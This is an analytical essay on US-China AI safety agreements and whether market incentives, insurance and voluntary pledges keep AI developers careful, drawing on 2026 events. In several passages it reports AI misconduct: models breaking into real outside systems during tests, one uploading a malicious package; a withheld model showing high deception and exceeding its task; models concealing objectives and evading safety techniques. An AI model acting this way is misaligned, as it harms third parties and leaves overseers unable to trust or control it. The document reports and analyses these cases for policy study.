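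The September visit produced more specific agreements. In talks in New York before the summit, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments then agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of their new AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

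The two published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and match almost word for word on the dialogue and the channel. But they use different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while China's English text uses "AI" throughout. Since the two governments published different accounts of the name, they could easily disagree later about what counts as an incident.

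American policy was also unsettled, with Trump publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials discussed them with China (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway.

The November controls took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders still agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition.

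The next day, Bessent gave a fuller account of a second understanding, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This extends a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the new understanding, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

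### Shared interests, and whether anyone can check them

None of these understandings depends on China becoming more like the United States. An incident channel requires only that both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American power utility, officials in Washington would want to know quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered it. If it had not, Beijing would want them to know that. The same would be true if the countries were reversed.

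Each side can also easily check whether the other is keeping this promise by sending test messages, since an unanswered one reveals a problem before a crisis does. But a test can't show whether the other side will answer when the subject embarrasses it. After American fighter jets shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses regular contact before anything goes wrong. This is sensible because officials who talk every month have more to lose by going silent.

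The military understanding is much harder to check. An army could say a human is "involved" whether an officer studies each target for an hour or presses a button every ten seconds to approve the software's proposals. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not which of these its army does, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect its command systems. "Major" is also undefined, so each side can decide which operations the promise covers.

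Both governments have a reason to comply, since no leader wants a machine to start a war. That may be enough in peacetime. During a war, a commander who waits for human approval could lose to one who doesn't, and each side would have to guess what the other was doing. The two presidents are relying on something close to a convergence assumption, because each trusts that the other's own interests will keep him to a promise that nobody can verify. This assumption is more modest than Clinton's, since Xi would be protecting his control over his own army, not giving up power.

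The "minimum guardrails" are the hardest to assess because they don't specify what is forbidden, so no one can tell whether they have been broken. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to decide what happens to the trade truce.

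## The argument that market incentives will make AI safe

Trump and Xi are relying on each other's self-interest in military AI. Governments that leave safety to AI companies also rely on self-interest, though they could pass laws instead. Their convergence assumption is that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, will make these models safe because unsafe ones lose money.

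### How safety could pay

Economists who study product safety generally accept that companies invest in safety when customers want safe products and can recognize them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied that reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. The version below adds later arguments about insurance and rivalry.

1. Customers pay more for a model that follows instructions, gets its facts right and keeps their data private.
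2. An accident costs the developer sales and reputation, so it spends money on preventing one.
3. Courts make developers pay for harm, and insurers charge the riskier ones more.
4. When one company shows that a safer model sells, its rivals have to match it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the fourth step a "race to the top". According to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's chief technology officer considers starting such a race core to the company's mission.

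The best historical support for the first step is training on human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety research, because nobody can write a formula for everything people want from a machine. In a 2022 paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that mostly continued whatever text it received. First, people wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then they ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to give answers that the second model predicted people would rank higher.

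People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one test, and produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method, which even a company that cared only about sales would have adopted.

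But human raters reward only what they notice. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, the trained models' output was more toxic than GPT-3's, because the training had made them better at following instructions. Anthropic researchers later found that raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

The evidence for a race to the top is thinner. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and how it will respond. Meta published its own in February 2025, the month by which companies had promised governments they would do so. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post about the company, makes the general point that shared regulatory pressure could produce similar frameworks, so they do not prove that Anthropic led its rivals to raise their standards.

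Some customers do reward companies for acting on principle. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company stood up to the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But those customers were responding to a public quarrel, which is much easier to follow than a safety test.

Anthropic does not rely on the market alone. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), the fullest recent case for market incentives, also denies that market forces alone can protect society.

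### When the incentives work

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not usually race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs costly to sell. They argue that AI companies face weaker forms of the same pressures, and their argument depends on three conditions.

The market argument depends on buyers being able to see the risk, and often they can't. A passenger cannot evaluate an aircraft's software, and a hospital cannot easily evaluate a neural network whose designers struggle to explain its decisions. The developer may not know the risk either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it would pay for every accident.

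**The company bears the loss.** In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as its customers. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction harms the defendant, who did not choose the product. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition in 2018 because the technology could be misused against people who never bought it. In Xinjiang the customers were the police, so sellers earned money from the people who did the harm.

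**The argument assumes that harm arrives early enough for buyers to learn from it.** Buyers learn from small, frequent failures, and they can't do that if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Lawsuits also take years, and Askell and colleagues point out that a developer with a sudden, enormous lead might not need its customers' approval.

They offer these points as a pessimistic case. Being first may matter less in AI than people suppose, since later companies can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. AI companies also employ people who do not want to hurt anyone, which gives the companies a reason to invest in safety even where it is not profitable.

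### A $1 billion precaution

The second condition can fail even when everyone knows the risk exactly. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the developer is worth $20 billion, it can cover at most $20 billion of the damage before going bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest.

society's average saving = 2% × $100 billion = $2 billion

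company's average saving = 2% × $20 billion = $0.4 billion

The precaution is worth twice its price to society, but the company would spend $1 billion to save $0.4 billion, so it declines.

Now suppose the law makes the company insure against the full $100 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $3 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the premium by $2 billion, so the company takes it.

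Voluntary insurance would not have this effect. A company that can lose only $20 billion has no reason to buy more coverage than that, and taking the precaution lowers the premium on $20 billion by only $0.4 billion. In this example, the required coverage has to exceed $50 billion before the precaution saves the company money. The insurer also has to be able to verify the precaution, or it will charge careful and careless companies the same premium.

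A direct mandate can work without an insurer. The company gains $0.6 billion by skipping the precaution, so the expected penalty has to exceed that amount. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the fine must exceed $1.2 billion. A regulator who can forbid the release does not need to calculate a fine. But the mandate's value depends on how well the regulator judges the precaution. If the precaution cut the risk by half a percentage point instead of two, society would spend $1 billion to save an expected $0.5 billion.

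The largest developers can lose far more than $20 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned stock listing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. BP survived a bill of about $65 billion for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A rich company therefore has good reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster if courts will make it pay. If a disaster costs trillions, however, the damage again exceeds what the company can lose.

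### A race with one winner

The company in this example has no rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined what competition adds, in a mathematical model that appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. It works like this:

1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete).
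2. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
4. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and a disaster is worth 0. If another team builds a safe AI, the losers get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity". At e = 0 they do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.
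5. Each team chooses the precautions that suit it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams trims its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the level of precautions. The cost is that the team, which had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, would now win with a more dangerous AI. The gain and the cost balance when

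precautions = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams and full enmity, precautions settle at one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases, always with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know all capabilities |
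|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these cases, the risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. The risk falls as μ grows, because skill then matters more in the race and skimping on precautions helps less.

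The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important result for the market argument is that teams cut precautions even though a disaster would ruin them too. Making a company bear its losses is therefore not enough to keep it careful if it regards losing to a competitor as almost as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues left out customers, however, and assumed a single finish line. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the market in proportion to speed and adds a chance that buyers discover a team's carelessness and refuse its product. If a careless company develops twice as fast as its one careful rival, it wins two-thirds of the market instead of the half it would win by being careful. Ignoring the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, the company does better by being careful once the chance of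 discovery exceeds 25 percent. Inspectors or journalists who raise that chance can improve safety a great deal without any new law on AI.

Experimental evidence supports the worry about teams that fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were playing a simplified game, so the result shows how people react to a race, not how a company with lawyers, investors and a safety team would.

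*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar argument to three present-day labs. Each gains commercially from arriving first but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, the three labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, would cut the chance only to about 54 percent, because all three would still be racing.

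Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and chose the strength of competition to fit an assumed research effort, so the results show what follows if that scenario is right. The labs' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers along the way, so the model cannot show whether customers would slow a careless lab.

Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs. Anthropic seems to agree, since Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. The company also warned investors that delaying a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

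### Insurance

Recent proposals for market-based governance try to create the conditions that Askell and colleagues found missing. Tomei and colleagues concentrate on insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks, supported by standard disclosures about how companies build and use AI. They explain how an investor might value an AI project:

risk-adjusted value = average return − (aversion to risk × variability of returns)

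Suppose a project returns $10 billion on average, its returns typically vary by $4 billion, and the investor's risk aversion is 0.5. To that investor, the project is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4, or $8 billion. Better information about accidents can lower that value and make the investor demand precautions. But Tomei and colleagues concede that the calculation counts only private returns. Accidents that would hurt only strangers who cannot sue change neither the average nor the variability.

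Insurance has improved safety before. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who installed new roofs after insurers raised premiums. In 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began insuring and inspecting steam boilers. Boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn which faults were dangerous.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes making insurance the main means of enforcement. Each high-risk system would receive a standard risk score, and insurers would refuse to cover uncertified systems. The paper argues that a system without insurance would be "commercially unusable".

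Insurers have instead been refusing to cover AI whether or not it is safe. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that they were preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market because he thinks it would speed adoption.

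Insurers have a sound commercial reason for this retreat. An insurer can pay for one burned house because the other houses it covers are still standing. But thousands of businesses depend on the same few AI models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

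Tomei and colleagues suggest spreading such losses with catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. Another model is the American law that makes owners of nuclear plants buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident through a common fund, but caps what they owe at about $16 billion. Like the company that could lose only $20 billion, the owners would not pay for damage above their cap.

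AI developers insure some of their customers themselves. Tomei and colleagues note that some providers promise unlimited compensation to keep sales up. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made such uncapped promises and that its own insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These promises give customers less reason to check a model, but as long as the developer stays solvent, they put the loss on the company best able to prevent it.

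### Audits and regulatory markets

An audit can help buyers see the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessment of the leading AI companies, with pressure for audits passing along the supply chain. A bank that knows it will have to pay when a model fails has a financial reason to prefer an audited one, which gives the developer a reason to pay for an audit. The proposal would also require audits for government purchases, especially in health and defense. It treats legal mandates as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, but warns that they could burden companies without improving safety.

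Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets in 2019. Under their plan, a government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could adapt faster than a legislature.

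Competition could also make private regulators lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would oversee the private regulators and could withdraw their licenses. The government would therefore have to measure results, which is hard when the goal is to prevent a rare disaster. The plan uses market competition but depends on the state to make companies take part.

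### Which risks the market handles

Applied to particular risks, the three conditions give very different answers.

| Risk | Does the buyer notice? | Who bears most of the loss? | Market pressure without new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, faulty code | Usually soon | Customer, then developer | Strong |
| Leaks of customers' data | Often, after the leak | Customer and developer | Fairly strong |
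| Flattering but wrong advice | Often not | Customer | Weak, sometimes perverse |
| Unfair screening of job applicants | Seldom | Applicants | Weak |
| Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The user wants the help | Strangers | Weak |
| Loss of control of a very capable AI system | Perhaps too late | Everyone | Weak |

The table shows the pressure on companies, but a company may do more than that pressure requires. Existing law also covers some of these harms. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not it uses software. A developer that fears a scandal will try to block requests for weapons, even though the victims would not be its customers.

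Commercial and safety work also overlap. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions, and people worried about losing control of much more powerful systems want the same of those systems. If the same techniques work for both, customers will pay for much of the research that prevents a catastrophe. Training on human feedback is an encouraging precedent, because safety researchers helped develop it and it made chatbots more useful to customers.

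The overlap ends if a model can behave well when people are checking and differently when they are not, because customers cannot reward the safer of two models if even the developers cannot identify it. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline.

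## What AI companies did under commercial pressure, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and their conduct since then is the best available test of the argument that market incentives will make AI safe. Many of these promises are voluntary commitments that no law enforces, and keeping them could be far more expensive than making them.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

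In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made eight commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, to share safety information with governments and one another, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. They intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

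In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. OpenAI earned 25 points, or 83 percent. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

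| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses it is not suitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every listed kind of danger | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

This pattern partly fits the market argument. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, while telling officials about its dangers wins few customers. But 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, even though a company that spends billions on a model has a strong commercial reason to prevent its theft. Some probably kept their security measures secret, and others barely develop models of their own. The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did.

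Some points were also too easy to earn. Companies that generated no audio or images still got full marks for watermarking them. Meta earned the child protection point by working with child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments, largely because the White House wording was vague.

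The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual business was already closer to the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a potentially much more costly promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the safety framework they had promised.

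It is hard to hold companies to the twelve published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in a young industry. The vague wording is a more serious problem, because outsiders often cannot predict what a company would do or tell afterward whether it kept its word.

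### The grades of July 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Plans for extreme risks |
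|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three companies with the highest grades also make the most capable models. This could mean that safety helps companies sell their models, as a supporter of the market argument might say, or only that rich companies can afford larger safety teams and more outside testing.

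The grades are also biased. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and two of its indicators give companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organized, so a careful company that disagreed with the institute would lose marks. Small changes in grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the boundary, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work since the last edition.

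The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. This finding is easier to check, because anyone can compare the documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

### How the promise to pause changed

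Anthropic's promise was among the most specific. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company would test its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold would need stricter safeguards, and if the company could not provide them in time, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

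Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. A footnote to the 2023 policy also rejects the excuse that a rival might be just as dangerous. It says another company's catastrophic model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk, because of the need to avoid a "race to the bottom."

Anthropic then loosened the details over several revisions.

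- **October 2024:** Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would now lead to more testing, where they had previously triggered stricter safeguards automatically.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it reached the one below.
- **May 2025:** It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its third safety level had to stop. It put that level's safeguards into effect the same month.

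Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon than to steal the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contains "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the second group, and the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors.

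| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
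| A close race with a careless rival | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The last row matters most because Anthropic's promise gives way when a rival is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race, a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions, so the promise offers the least protection when it is most needed.

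Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a review of its own policy. The thresholds had proved ambiguous because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave unclear results and finished after newer models had appeared. Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. According to a report from the research institute RAND, stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

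The policy also includes the argument that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and in Gan's model of three competing labs, restraint by one lab also achieved much less than a rule for all. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it rejected a version of it in its footnote. Since then, competition had grown and the thresholds had come closer. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

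Critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic published them. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

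The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to dangers that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or if the trust asks for a review. These measures help outsiders see the risk, which is one of the conditions for the market argument, but they do not stop a release.

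Other companies moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. They objected that developers would race to the bottom if each excused itself when its rivals were careless.

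The companies made these changes partly because the early thresholds were hard to measure. But they also made the new rules depend on what their rivals do, which is unusually direct evidence that competitive pressure weakened the promises. The race to the top that Anthropic had hoped to start led to several safety frameworks, and later to similar exceptions in several of them.

### A training pause and a withheld model

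Companies with weaker promises still sometimes held back. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing a new version of its safety framework.

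Six weeks later, OpenAI abandoned a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

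This is the best evidence for the market argument so far, because no law required OpenAI to withhold the model. But customers would probably have noticed these faults, and businesses do not want a programming agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so caution also served sales. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The decision shows that a leading company will give up some weeks of sales for safety, but not how long it would wait if a rival were about to take its customers.

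The leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for help in slowing AI development. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had joined a call for a slower pace that September. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to work for international agreement on when development should "slow or stop", and to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support".

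According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies' earlier statements committed each of them to pause only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. That would need an agreement far beyond anything Trump and Xi have discussed. But companies that ask for a common rule also concede that they do not expect competition to produce enough caution without one.

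### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

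These incidents count against the market argument because market pressure reaches a model mainly after its release, and these models were still in testing. Customers could not have avoided the danger by choosing another product, and the owners of the outside systems were exposed whether or not they were customers. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap at OpenAI, which had disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had used it widely.

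AI companies may keep more of their strongest models internal. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down.

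The article cannot show how many employees hold these views. But people who work on the models can see evidence that customers cannot, and many of them own shares that would gain from a successful release. Their doubts therefore deserve more weight than those of a competitor or a campaigner. Staff who raise doubts also provide a check that customers cannot, as long as they feel free to speak. The safety index's reviewers found that several companies' treatment of dissent did not match their written whistleblower policies.

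### Whether customers and investors punished anyone

If the market enforces safety, companies should lose customers or market value after safety incidents, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the 2026 break-ins became known, so economists cannot measure how the news affected their share prices. The other available cases are mixed.

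- **Google, 2023:** Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Microsoft had just shown its own AI search engine, so investors were probably worried about a weak product more than a dangerous one.
- **xAI, 2026:** The company announced in January that it had raised $20 billion, while users were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Investors had probably agreed to most of the deal before the scandal, so the sum shows only that the scandal did not stop it.
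- **Meta, 2026:** A jury finding over children's safety cost it $375 million, which is less than one day of its revenue. The case concerned its platforms in general, not its AI models.
- **Anthropic, 2026:** It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract.

Consumers rewarded Anthropic for keeping limits on its model by downloading its app, as Axios reported at the time, but a very large customer that had wanted fewer limits punished the company for keeping them. Demand for safety depends on which customers a company serves and what they want the model to do.

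Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and the Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of such cases. Large verdicts would add to the pressure from customers and could change how much companies spend on protecting users, but they would come years after the harm.

### What the law required in December 2026

In 2023 American policy on frontier AI safety relied heavily on voluntary commitments. By December 2026 legislators had replaced some of that reliance with law, more in some places than in others.

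| Rule | In force | What it asks of the largest developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Yes, but voluntary | Give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | None in the order |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
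| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Commission powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; let the Commission evaluate models | Up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |

The federal framework is less voluntary than it looks. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, released days earlier. The department let them return on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports one view that this amounts to licensing in practice. Officials thus already act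 on the belief that companies will not always restrain themselves, but they decide case by case. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet.

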